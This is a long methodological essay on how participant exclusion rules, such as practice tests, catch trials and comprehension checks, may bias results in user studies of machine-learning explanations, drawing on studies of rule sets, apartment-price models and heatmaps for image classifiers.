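- Counterfactual: would that answer change if it were rainy instead of sunny? Rule 2 would now apply instead of Rule 1, but it allows vegetables, so the answer would stay the same.

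One experiment in each domain varied explanation length, using 2, 5 or 10 rules with 2 or 5 terms on the right-hand side of each. Another varied the number of new concepts between 1 and 5. A rule set might define "windy" as "checking the news or coughing" and use that name in later rules, or write out the whole phrase every time. The last experiment varied how often the terms describing the alien's situation appeared in the rules, from 2 to 5 times. Participants saw every version in their experiment, and the researchers told them to put accuracy first and speed second.

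### The practice questions

After a tutorial, participants answered three practice questions, one of each kind. Anyone who made a mistake got a second set of three. The researchers excluded everyone who failed to get all three right in at least one set, and then six more people who had spent over five minutes on a single question. These are the numbers they analysed, out of 150 in each experiment:

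| What varied | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 59 | 69 |
| New concepts | 62 | 55 |
| Repeated terms | 70 | 52 |

The practice questions removed 527 people, or 59% of recruits. They were also a noisy test of ability. If all the questions were equally hard, someone who usually gets 80% of them right would pass about 76% of the time, and someone who gets 60% right would pass about 39%. Some capable people must have failed by getting just one question wrong in each set.

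### What slowed people down

New concepts had the largest effect on response time. Each one added about 6 seconds in both domains, so going from one to five added over 20 seconds. Naming the concepts made people slower than writing them out in full, by 8 seconds for recipes and 13 for medicines, which surprised the researchers. Going from 2 rules to 10 added 8 or 9 seconds. Repeating terms added a few seconds at most, and the effect was not statistically significant.

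After Lage and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, the effect of length was significant in only one domain. They write that this domain was recipes, but their table shows it was medicines. Their 2018 workshop version covers only the recipe experiments and gives the same recipe figures, so the error is in the text.

No change to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy, but the data do not rule out a modest loss. Each extra term on the right-hand side of the rules lowered the estimated odds of a correct answer by about 13% for medicines and 11% for recipes. By the medicine estimate, the three extra terms in the longer version would reduce someone's accuracy from 90% to about 86%. The p-value for medicines was 0.011, too high to count as significant among 66 tests.

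### What the practice questions could have changed

Everyone who passed the practice questions saw both the short and the long rule sets, so the differences in response time can't have come from excluding different people from different conditions. But the exclusions could have changed the size of the effects, since people who struggle with logic may slow down more, or make more mistakes, when the rules get complicated.

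An earlier study by the same group, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), used easier practice questions. It recruited 600 people for similar experiments that used only verification questions. Participants had to get three practice questions right, or two out of two on a second attempt, and 452 people remained in the analysis. The table shows the change in response time in seconds, calculated from the two studies' regression estimates.

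| | 2018, recipes | 2018, medicines | 2019, recipes | 2019, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of recruits analysed | 78% | 72% | 42% | 39% |
| 10 rules instead of 2 | +30 | +26 | +8 | +9 |
| 5 new concepts instead of 1 | +34 | +18 | +24 | +24 |
| Concepts named, not written out | +15 | +12 | +8 | +13 |
| Terms repeated 5 times instead of 2 | +7 | +6 | +3 | +6 |

All the effects have the same direction in both studies, so the finding that complexity slows people down does not depend on the stricter test. The surprising result about named concepts also appeared in both. The ranking of the effects is less certain. In 2019, new concepts slowed people down far more than length did, while in 2018 the two effects were close for recipes and length had the larger effect for medicines. The effect of repetition was significant for recipes in 2018 but not significant in 2019. We would expect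 these differences if the stricter test had removed the people whom long and repetitive rules slow down most. But the questions and the rule sets also changed between the studies, so the differences can't be attributed to screening.

The practice questions are most likely to have hidden effects on accuracy. Requiring three correct answers in a row selects people who rarely make mistakes, even when explanations are complex. In 2018, when the test was easier, longer explanations significantly lowered accuracy and additional concepts significantly raised it, but only for medicines. Narayanan and colleagues still considered the effects on accuracy weak. They attributed this partly to having told people to avoid mistakes, which meant that harder questions would mostly take longer, and partly to having excluded people who made many errors in practice. In 2019 the researchers mentioned only the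 instructions when they explained the null result, although they acknowledged elsewhere that the exclusions may have raised accuracy overall.

Including the people who failed the practice questions might not have shown a larger drop in accuracy as the rules got more complex. If they were already guessing on the simplest rules, their accuracy couldn't have fallen much further.

### Response times from correct answers only

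The analysis of response times added a second selection, because it included only questions that participants had answered correctly. This is reasonable, because a quick wrong answer does not show that an explanation is easy to use. But the complexity of the rules can affect whether someone answers correctly, so this is a post-treatment exclusion of single answers rather than whole participants. Unlike screening on the practice questions, it can bias the comparison between short and long rule sets.

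Averaging response times over correct answers only could bias the comparison in either direction. In an invented example, people who work through the rules are always right, and they take 30 seconds with a short set and 50 with a long one. On 10% of the short sets and 30% of the long ones, people give up after 10 seconds and guess, with an even chance of being right. The true difference in average time is 10 seconds, but among correct answers it is 14, because half of the quick guesses are wrong and therefore excluded. If instead nobody guesses, but a fifth of people get lost in the long rules and answer wrongly after 90 seconds, the true difference is 28 seconds, but among correct answers it is 20.

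Accuracy varied little with rule complexity, so this bias is probably small for the main results. It matters more when comparing types of question. In the length experiments, counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and their odds of being answered correctly were only about a fifth to a quarter as high. Many more counterfactual answers were therefore excluded from the time comparison, so the true difference in time could be noticeably larger or smaller.

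### Careless or unable?

The researchers gave two different accounts of the people they excluded. In the first paper, Lage and colleagues wrote that the practice questions helped filter out the many participants who were "simply breezing through the experiment to get their payment". Later that year, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) published the same data at a crowdsourcing conference, in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*. There they defended the rule as a way to select people with a basic competence in logic. They argued that real users of such systems would be experts with training, which the researchers could not provide in a 20-minute online task. They acknowledged that some of the excluded people could have learned the task with more practice, and that the rule had removed over half the sample, probably because the questions were hard for laypeople.

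Excluding careless people mostly removes noise, while excluding people who tried and failed changes whom the results describe. The 2018 study allows a rough estimate of how many recruits were guessing. Its practice questions had two possible answers, so someone guessing at random would pass 34% of the time. About 24.5% of recruits failed. If all of them were guessing, and nobody else failed, guessers made up about 0.245 / 0.66 ≈ 37% of recruits. In 2019, 59% failed the harder test. Unless guessing had become much more common, at least a fifth of the 2019 recruits must have failed while making some effort. Trying and failing therefore seems a better explanation than carelessness, though both kinds of people were probably present.

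Passing the test may not have been enough if the purpose was to find stand-ins for experts. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018), a separate project, used a similar practice test in pilots on Mechanical Turk. Response times among those who passed still varied so much that the researchers abandoned the platform. They switched to machine learning graduate students and postdocs, excluded none of their responses, and got less variable data from only seven to nine people per model. They concluded that studies should recruit the people who will use the models. The switch also let them test the same people repeatedly, which accounts for some of the improvement.

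### Later studies with similar tests

Members of the group continued to exclude people who failed practice questions. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) asked crowdworkers to predict how an AI agent would move through a maze. Some explanations described the agent's behaviour in full, while contrastive ones described only how it differed from a simple strategy that participants had memorised. Participants had two attempts to get three practice questions right, and 36 of 87 failed. Among those who passed, contrastive explanations were never significantly better, even when they were much shorter, and in some conditions they were slower to use.

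This paper is more open about what its exclusions imply, stating that the results may not apply to the general population, only to people comfortable with such a task. The researchers also kept wrong answers when they analysed response times, which avoids the second selection in the 2019 study. They dropped pairs of answers in which one had taken more than two minutes, but found the same statistical results without this rule. They reported no such check for the practice questions, which removed 41% of the sample.

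The maze study retrained participants who made a mistake on any of five questions about the memorised strategy, instead of excluding them. They reread the instructions and retook the questions until they passed. When the researchers tested recall midway, 98% of the people in the analysis still remembered the strategy. But the strategy was only three short sentences, and these people had already passed the other practice test, so repeated training might work less well for a harder task or a wider group.

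*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) used the alien medicine task to study overreliance on AI advice. Participants on Prolific used a set of rules to choose a medicine, and most also received an AI's recommendation with a short explanation. They had two attempts at three practice questions, with feedback, and 44 of 207 people failed in the first experiment and 75 of 403 in the second. The researchers paid these people $2 and ended their sessions immediately, so nobody knows how they would have used the advice. People who can't work through the rules themselves have the most reason to accept whatever the AI recommends, so the reported overreliance rates, such as 59% under time pressure when the advice came first, may be too low for crowdworkers in general.

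None of these later studies reports how people who failed the practice questions performed on the main task. The 2018 study could have, because all 600 participants, including the 147 who failed, finished the experiment. Analysing the answers of those 147 separately would show whether complexity affects them differently, without recruiting anyone new.

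## Transparent price models and the errors people overlooked

Lage and colleagues analysed about two-fifths of the people they recruited, whereas Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues kept all but one of 3,800 in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021; preprint 2018). In the paper's four preregistered experiments, crowdworkers estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Surprisingly, people who could see how the model worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes.

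The researchers think this happened because a screen full of numbers kept people from noticing that an apartment was unusual. Exclusion rules often remove participants who fail to notice things, so a study with stricter rules might have excluded the people who produced the finding.

### A model that overvalued bathrooms

Participants saw eight features of each apartment, including its size, its maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Nearly all the apartments had sold on New York's Upper West Side between 2013 and 2015. The simpler of two models used only two of the features:

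price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

One model predicted apartment prices from two features, bathrooms and size, and the other used all eight features, with the same weights for those two. In the first experiment, some participants saw a model's formula (a "clear" model) and others saw only its predictions (a "black box"). There were four such groups, one for each combination of model and presentation, and a fifth group had no model. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for all but one of the test apartments, so the four groups differed almost only in what they saw of the model. The gap between the clear and black-box groups is therefore an explanation effect.

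Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the true price after each one. Everyone then went on to twelve more apartments, however badly they had done in practice. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

The last two apartments were meant to make the models err. Apartment 11, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. The researchers invented apartment 12, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models predicted a price of about $1.5 million, mostly because of the bathrooms.

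### Light screening and one exclusion

Workers had to be in the United States and have an approval rating above 97%, and nobody could take part in more than one of the four experiments. After reading the instructions, workers had to say how many of the eight features the model used. According to the page, they needed the correct answer to proceed, which suggests they could try again after a mistake. If so, careless readers had to go back to the instructions but could still take part.

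Allowing another try was a good choice here because people assigned to a clear model had already read a description of its formula. If one wrong answer had ended the session, the clear and black-box groups could have lost different kinds of people.

The researchers recruited 1,250 people for the first experiment. Its five groups (248, 247, 247, 256 and 252) add up to that number, and the statistical tests used all 1,250 people. The groups in the second and fourth experiments also add up to the numbers recruited, 750 and 800. In the third, the researchers dropped one of the 1,000 participants, who had reported technical difficulties.

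These totals leave out anyone who quit partway and was replaced. The similar group sizes don't show that dropout was even. Chance alone would produce five groups this equal less than 1% of the time, so the software was probably assigning new arrivals to the smallest group, which would hide uneven dropout.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues defended their light screening in a footnote. They argued that some workers lie about themselves to get into studies, but random assignment should spread them evenly across the groups, so comparisons between groups remain valid. This is right for characteristics people had before the study, but random assignment doesn't protect against bias from post-treatment exclusion.

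### What people did with the formula

The table shows average results for the ten typical apartments in the first experiment. "Error in guessing the model" is the distance between the model's prediction and the participant's guess of that prediction. The other columns concern the participant's own estimate of the price.

| Group | Error in guessing the model | Distance from the model | Distance from the real price |
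|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Clear, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black box, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Showing people the model's formula clearly helped them predict its output when it had two features but not when it had eight, and the group shown the eight-feature formula had the largest errors of the four. The researchers had also expected people to follow the transparent two-feature model more closely than the eight-feature black box, but found no significant difference (p = 0.5). People made much more accurate estimates with any of the models than without one, though they would have done better still by copying the model's predictions.

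Light screening probably didn't hide a large effect on how closely people followed the model. By a rough calculation from the reported figures, the clear two-feature model could have brought estimates at most about $10,000 closer to its predictions. If 30% of participants had ignored the display entirely, the effect among the rest could have been up to about $14,000, or about 1% of the average apartment's sale price of $1.2 million.

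For apartment 12, participants with a clear model gave an average estimate of about $1.43 million, against roughly $1.3 million for those with a black box. The clear-model groups' estimates were significantly closer to the model's price (p = 0.003). The apartment was invented and has no true price, so calling this a missed mistake relies on the researchers' judgement that the model had overpriced it. That judgement seems safe, given how the model priced apartment 11.

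For apartment 11, the groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's prediction, but the clear groups' estimates were further from the real price (p < 0.001). These results can both be true because the first measure does not account for direction. An estimate $200,000 above the model's price counts the same as one $200,000 below it, although only the lower one corrects the model's overestimate.

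Before the first experiment, the researchers guessed that transparency would help people catch mistakes, but they preregistered only that the groups would differ. Before the second, they predicted that transparency would make people worse at it. They divided all the prices by ten to match typical US prices and recruited 750 new people. The pattern was the same as in the first experiment. The model priced apartment 12 at about $150,000. On average, people with a clear model priced it at about $141,000, and people with a black box at about $127,000.

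### Estimating first, and a warning

The third experiment was meant to measure trust in another way, called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Participants estimated all twelve prices before they knew that a model existed, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. The weight they gave a prediction was 0 if they ignored it and 1 if they adopted it. Average weights were between 0.55 and 0.64 in the four main groups, with no significant difference between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. The harm from transparency also disappeared. On both unusual apartments, participants with clear models deviated from the predictions about as much as those with black boxes.

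Weight of advice requires an exclusion rule because its formula divides by zero when someone's first estimate equals the model's prediction. The researchers could safely exclude those cases because people made their first estimates before seeing anything that differed between groups. In a smaller trial run, participants had revised each estimate before moving on to the next apartment, and those with the clear two-feature model soon began making first estimates close to its predictions. The rule would have excluded answers partly because of which group participants were in, so the researchers changed the design to keep the group from influencing first estimates.

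The researchers suggested two possible reasons why the harm had disappeared. First, people who had already priced an apartment themselves had probably examined it carefully before the formula could distract them. Second, they could see their own first estimate when they made their final one, whereas people in the earlier experiments saw their guess at the model's prediction. For anyone who could simulate the model well, that guess would have been too high.

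The fourth experiment distinguished between these explanations. Participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, and they saw only the two-feature model. Half of the 800 participants also saw a warning in red that the apartment's mix of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The table gives the average estimates for two invented apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

| Apartment | Model | Clear | Black box | Clear, with warning | Black box, with warning |
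|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.5m | $1.43m | $1.32m | $1.27m | $1.27m |
| 350 square feet | $1.1m | $1.03m | $0.92m | $0.89m | $0.84m |

Without the warning, the clear model again led to higher estimates, by about $110,000 for both apartments. Nobody had a guess at the model's prediction on the screen, so anchoring on that guess can't fully explain the gap. With the warning, the gap vanished for the larger apartment and fell to about $50,000 for the smaller one, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

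The evidence that the warning removed the harm is therefore strong for one apartment and weaker for the other. A rough calculation from the reported test statistics suggests that the drop from $110,000 to $50,000 could easily be due to chance. The warning pointed out the odd layout but also included a request to take it into account when making predictions, so some people may have lowered their estimates because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

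### How well established is the harm?

In three of the four experiments, transparency made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The exception had a plausible explanation, which the fourth experiment then tested. But the same team ran all four, using one task and similar crowdworkers, and no independent group seems to have repeated them. Later papers still treat the result as settled. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025), for example, cites it when stating that information overload from transparent systems makes people less able to detect errors.

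In the closest recent experiment, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), participants predicted demand for bicycles with a transparent or a black-box model, and their average error did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.09). This is consistent with the small differences for typical apartments, but average error over a whole task is weak evidence of whether people catch a rare, glaring mistake.

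### A check that could have removed the finding

In the 2018 preprint, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues called the red warning an "attention check", a name they dropped in the published version. The warning gave people information and removed nobody, so it was not an attention check in the usual sense. For a normal check, the researchers could have asked people how many bathrooms the last apartment had and excluded everyone who answered wrongly.

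The figures for the larger apartment allow a rough estimate of what would have happened. Assume that the warning made everyone notice the odd layout, that people who notice it give an average estimate of $1.27 million, and that people who miss it accept the model's $1.5 million. To produce the averages without a warning, the share who missed it must have been

- (1.43 − 1.27) / (1.50 − 1.27) ≈ 70% with the clear model
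- (1.32 − 1.27) / (1.50 − 1.27) ≈ 22% with the black box.

A check that excluded all of these people would leave 59 of 195 participants in the clear group and 158 of 202 in the black-box group. Both groups would then average $1.27 million, and transparency would appear to do no harm. This would be a severe case of post-treatment exclusion, because the formula would have caused most of the failures in the clear group.

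An exclusion rule could have hidden this finding, but only if it was good at identifying the people who had failed to notice the layout. If half of them answered the check question correctly anyway, perhaps by guessing, the gap would shrink only from $110,000 to about $95,000 and would probably still be significant. If the check excluded 80% of them, the gap would be about $60,000, and with so many people gone from the clear group, it would probably not be significant.

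The estimate also assumes that the researchers are right about the cause. The formula may instead have persuaded people. Someone who reads that each bathroom is worth $350,000 may see all three bathrooms, add up the value and decide that $1.5 million is fair. These participants would pass any question about bathrooms, so excluding the people who failed would leave much of the effect in place. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure what people were thinking while they decided. Eye tracking or interviews could help separate the two explanations.

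Other common exclusion rules could also have affected the results. Discarding prices far from the model's as implausible would remove the people who had corrected its mistake, and discarding anyone who repeatedly entered the model's prediction unchanged would remove some who had missed the mistake.

### Careless people and overloaded people

A supporter of strict screening could reply that ordinary attention checks do not test for this failure, because a participant can read carefully and still be overwhelmed by a crowded screen. If carelessness and overload are separate problems, excluding careless participants should not remove the harm from transparency. It might even make the harm easier to detect, because participants who ignore the formula can't be distracted by it.

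The experiments support much of this reply. People with the clear two-feature model were the best at predicting its output, so as a group they were paying attention to the display. Participants' guesses at the model's predictions also improved during the first experiment, which is evidence against fatigue. In the fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no difference in how far participants deviated from the model on an ordinary apartment shown between the two odd ones. A general lack of effort among people with clear models would probably have affected these results too.

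Participants who saw the full formula of the eight-feature model were the worst at guessing its predictions, and their own price estimates were slightly less accurate than those of the other three groups with a model. The researchers found this pattern only after looking at the data, but it is what overload would produce, and it also looks like carelessness. A rule that dropped people with large errors to screen out those who were not trying would probably remove more people from this group than from any other.

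Overload can also make people fail an ordinary check. An instruction to select a particular answer is easier to miss beside a formula with eight coefficients than on an empty page. YouGov found that even a line break can change how many people pass. If the instruction appears on the same screen as the model, more people in the clear groups could therefore fail, even if they were just as conscientious as the others when they started.

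A check before random assignment would avoid this problem, but it could still make the effect smaller if the people who fail it are also the most easily distracted by a crowded screen. That is an open question. Researchers could test it by giving everyone the early check, letting those who fail continue, and comparing the effect of transparency between those who passed and those who failed.

Reanalysing the published data can't settle this question. The researchers posted their data and code in a public repository under the account name Foroughp, so anyone can rerun the analysis with other exclusion rules. But in the first experiment, participants saw the model from the first practice apartment onward, so any rule based on their performance would rely on behaviour that the model's presentation may have changed. Only the third experiment recorded participants' estimates before they saw a model,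 and in that experiment transparency did no harm.

Researchers could still usefully ask about the odd layout if they treated the answers as a study outcome. They could report how many people in each group noticed the third bathroom and keep everyone in the price comparison. If 30% noticed it with a clear model and 78% with a black box, as in the rough estimate above, that would be direct evidence for the overload explanation, which now rests mainly on how people responded to a warning.

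## Catch trials and comprehension tests in studies of visual explanations

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues excluded almost nobody. Studies of visual explanations often have much stricter exclusion rules. These explanations use heatmaps, example images or generated pictures to show how an image classifier works. Three such studies kept between half and two-thirds of the people or answers they collected, and their conclusions differed on whether explanations help. Their checks differed, but so did their tasks and the explanations they tested.

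### Heatmaps for people who can read heatmaps

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether heatmaps help people learn how a classifier behaves. A heatmap colours the parts of an image that counted most towards the classifier's answer. In each of three rounds, Mechanical Turk workers studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Nobody saw heatmaps while predicting, so people could do well only if they had learned something general about the classifier.

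Each person was in one of eight groups. Six groups studied heatmaps made by different methods and one saw no heatmaps. The last group saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the image and had nothing to do with the classifier, in case any heatmap at all made people try harder. Colin and colleagues ran the experiment with three sets of images:

- huskies and wolves, which the classifier told apart by the background, such as snow
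- leaves from two plant families, which differ in details such as veins and edges
- red foxes and kit foxes, which the classifier often confused

Participants had to pass three checks. The first was a practice session on pictures of cats, a simplified version of the main task that tested whether they could read and use heatmaps. The wording suggests that participants were excluded if they made even one mistake on its five test images. They then took a quiz on the instructions and had to answer every question correctly on the first try. Finally, each of the three tests included a catch trial, which showed an image that participants had just studied and could still see on the screen along with the classifier's answer. Anyone who missed a catch trial was excluded.

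The practice session and the quiz came before random assignment, so they did not bias the comparison between groups. But they selected for people whom heatmaps can help, so the average benefit for crowdworkers in general could be smaller.

Colin and colleagues gathered data from 1,150 people and analysed 723, or 63%. They don't report how many people failed each check, or how many they recruited for each set of images. Most of the people excluded may have been paying attention. Someone with a 95% chance of getting each practice image and catch trial right would get all eight right only 66% of the time.

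The table shows how often people predicted the classifier's answer correctly, averaged over the three tests.

| Images | People analysed | No heatmap | Best method | Worst method | Methods significantly better than no heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 242 | 62% | 82% | 66% | 3 of 6 |
| Leaves | 240 | 75% | 85% | 80% | 3 of 6 |
| Foxes | 241 | 60% | 60% | 54% | 0 of 6 |

The practice session makes the failure with foxes more convincing. If people chosen for their ability to read heatmaps learned nothing useful from them, people who failed the practice session would probably not have done better. The gains with huskies and leaves are harder to generalise. The best method for huskies added about 21 points, but the average gain across everyone would have been about 13 if the 37% of people who were excluded had gained nothing.

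Colin and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure in the images. The regions that matter for red foxes and kit foxes look much alike, so a heatmap can show which regions the classifier uses without showing which features it uses within them. In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) later summarised the work as showing that heatmaps are enough to find biases in simple cases but don't help in complex ones, and said that this emerged from tests with "actual users". The participants were experienced crowdworkers who had already shown that they could use a heatmap.

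### Invented animals and a simple baseline

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, asked whether explanations reveal a model's biases better than simply looking at its answers. They trained a neural network to tell apart two invented animals built from blocks, "Peeky" and "Stretchy". The animals differ in the position of their legs, but the researchers also made colour and block shape partly predictive. Each participant saw one of three displays:

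- The baseline was a grid of 50 images, sorted into columns by how sure the network was of its answer.
- The counterfactuals were rows of generated images in which an animal changed step by step, moving the network's answer from one animal to the other.
- The concepts were groups of example images with highlighted regions, each group representing a pattern that the network had picked up.

Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network and gave a written reason. Leg position, colour and block shape were relevant, while background and posture were not.

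The researchers recruited people on Prolific who had an academic degree, spoke fluent English and had an approval rate of at least 90%. Participants watched three tutorial videos and took a comprehension test after each one. Those who failed a test could study the material and try again, but anyone who failed a second time or skipped a video was excluded. These and other automatic rules, all preregistered, removed 63 people from a first study of the baseline alone and 145 from the main study. The researchers replaced them until 50 people had finished the first study and 240 had finished the main one.

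Two annotators then read the written reasons and removed people who had copied and pasted answers or seriously misunderstood the instructions. This removed another 7 people from one study and 48 from the other, leaving 43 and 192. Counting the people who were replaced, the studies kept 38% and 50% of their participants, respectively.

| | Baseline | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who finished | 80 | 80 | 80 |
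| People analysed | 71 | 62 | 59 |
| Overall accuracy | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |
| Leg position | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals were not significantly better than the baseline overall (p = 0.441), partly because gains on some attributes and losses on others cancelled out. Counterfactuals helped people notice the roles of leg position and colour, but the generated images also changed slightly in background colour, which led some people to think that the background mattered. The researchers had not preregistered this breakdown by attribute.

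People who saw concepts did worse than chance. Many of them expected a relevant attribute to be highlighted completely and in every image, which rarely happened.

### Could the annotators have changed the result?

The annotators removed 9 people from the baseline group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 21 from the concept group. Chance alone would produce differences this large only about 5% of the time. These were post-treatment exclusions, and the display could have affected them because people who find an explanation confusing are more likely to write a confused reason.

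The preregistration allowed such exclusions as an exception, for people who passed the automatic rules but whose written answers revealed a serious misunderstanding that the tests had not covered. The researchers also promised to report these cases in detail in the appendix. They used the exception to exclude a fifth of the people who finished, and the published appendix has no such report.

The paper doesn't analyse all 240 people, but a rough check using its averages shows that the concept group would still do worse than the baseline whatever the excluded people had scored. Even if all 21 people removed from the concept group had scored perfectly and all 9 removed from the baseline group had scored zero, the baseline would lead by 72% to 50%.

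The comparison between counterfactuals and the baseline is less certain. If all the excluded participants had been guessing, including them would bring accuracy to about 77% in both groups. The difference would still not be significant, but counterfactuals would lose their small lead. Their advantage on leg position would shrink from 14 points to about 7 and would probably no longer be significant. The evidence that counterfactuals help with particular attributes therefore depends more on the exclusions than the main null result does.

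This check can't include the 145 people the automatic rules removed, because they never finished. One of the tutorial videos explained the display the participant would use, so a more confusing display could have caused more failures there too.

### Recruiting until enough people pass

Sixt and colleagues replaced people who failed the automatic rules until each group had exactly 80 finishers. This is a common way to reach the planned number of participants. Researchers using it decide when to stop without looking at the effect, so it differs from recruiting until a result becomes significant, which produces false positives.

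A quota hides uneven losses. Suppose a study needs 63 people in each of two groups, and 80% pass the checks in one group but only 50% in the other. The researchers would have to recruit about 79 people for the first group and 126 for the second. If the paper reported only the final 63 in each group, readers would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used a quota of 63 for a much larger experiment. They tested whether the internal workings of image models are easier to understand when the models are larger or trained on more data. They examined single units, small parts of a network that respond to particular features such as stripes or feathers.

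In each trial, participants saw nine reference images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Some participants saw real photographs as references, while others saw images that an algorithm had generated to activate the unit. The nine models ranged from GoogLeNet, then almost a decade old, to ConvNeXt, released in 2022.

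Only workers in six English-speaking countries with at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99% could take part. The researchers then rejected the work of anyone who

- needed too many attempts at the practice trials (more than two according to the main text, more than three according to the appendix)
- spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions
- got fewer than four of five catch trials right
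- finished in under 135 seconds or took more than 2,500
- chose the image in the same position in more than 90% of trials.

The researchers collected 133,310 trials, of which 76,000 (57%) passed. Another 10,570 failed only because a technical fault had let workers take part again. Excluding those repeat trials, 38% came from workers who had failed a quality check.

Participants who saw real photographs answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs seemed slightly harder. Real photographs also helped more than generated images for every model tested with both. These findings apply to single units in image classifiers from 2014 to 2022 and don't show whether today's models are easier to understand by other methods.

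Zimmermann and colleagues analysed only the answers that passed their quality checks, but they released the rejected answers too. Including the rejected answers would probably not reveal a benefit of scale. If everyone who failed a check was guessing, including them would lower accuracy from 80% to about 69% and shrink any difference between models by 38%. A new difference could appear if participants failed the checks more often for some models than for others. The paper gives the number of people who failed each check but does not break that number down by model, so finding out would require the released data.

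### The same question in a laboratory and online

The group had earlier tested whether crowdworkers give the same answer as people in a laboratory. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the original laboratory experiment, in which ten people chose correctly 92% of the time with real photographs and 82% with generated images. In a second experiment, with 23 people, those who knew about neural networks did not do significantly better than those who didn't (p = 0.44).

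Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, repeated the comparison on Mechanical Turk. They used similar checks and replaced people who failed until they had 260 participants. Accuracy was 84% with real photographs and 65% with generated images.

The conclusion was the same online, but the gap grew from 10 points to 19. Remaining carelessness would not widen the gap, because guessing makes gaps smaller. About 19% of the online participants would have to be guessing to lower accuracy from 92% to 84%, but 53% would have to be guessing to lower it from 82% to 65%. Crowdworkers may have found the generated images especially hard, but the design had also changed. Each person in the laboratory worked with both kinds of image and did many more trials, which could have helped them learn to read the generated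 ones.

The checks in the 2021 paper's main experiment had a less obvious problem. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the one they thought would activate a unit more. Of 323 crowdworkers, 250 passed all the checks. Accuracy was 60% without reference images, about 67% with generated ones, and equally high with other kinds of reference image.

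Participants with reference images had to get all four practice trials in a block right within five attempts. Those without reference images did not have to, because the practice trials had no obvious answers for them. The groups with explanations may therefore have contained more capable people, which could account for some of the 7-point gain. Two of the researchers also did the task in every condition, and their results were only 1% to 6% better than the crowdworkers'. This is evidence against a large bias, though they had designed the task. The comparison between kinds of reference image doesn't have this problem, since all the groups with reference images had to meet the same requirement.

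### How strict is a catch trial?

Whether a catch trial removes the right people depends on how many mistakes researchers allow. The table compares the rules in three of these studies, which all gave participants two options per trial. The careful participant in the last column gets each catch trial right 95% of the time.

| Study | Catch trials needed to pass | Chance that a guesser passes | Chance that a careful participant passes |
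|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021 | 2 of 3 | 50% | 99% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | 4 of 5 | 19% | 98% |
| Colin and colleagues | 3 of 3 | 13% | 86% |

Requiring four correct answers out of five excludes almost as many guessers as requiring three out of three, but it excludes far fewer careful participants. The 2021 rule alone would let half of all guessers through, so that study relied more on its other checks.

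*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing whether people notice that an image has been altered, excludes participants only if they fail at least two of six attention checks, so a single accidental failure does not exclude anyone. It puts all six checks in the first three-quarters of the task, so that participants are less likely to fail because they are tired.

The same rule can remove very different shares of two samples. In two studies of packing problems, Pegler and colleagues excluded people who missed both catch trials, or who pressed the "Duplicated solutions" button at least twice when the solutions were different. This rule removed 41 of 114 people from the exploratory study but only 14 of 87 from the confirmatory one.

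At the other extreme, a catch trial can be so easy that almost no one fails it. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) included one obvious heatmap among the 31 that each participant judged, and 98% of 200 people answered it correctly. Excluding four people is unlikely to change a conclusion, but passing one easy question is weak evidence that the other 196 worked carefully.

### Different checks or different tasks?

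The three main studies kept similar shares of the data they collected (63%, 50% and 57%), so overall strictness does not explain why their conclusions differ. However, Colin and colleagues selected people who could use a heatmap, while Sixt and colleagues selected graduates who were willing to watch three videos and could explain their answers in writing.

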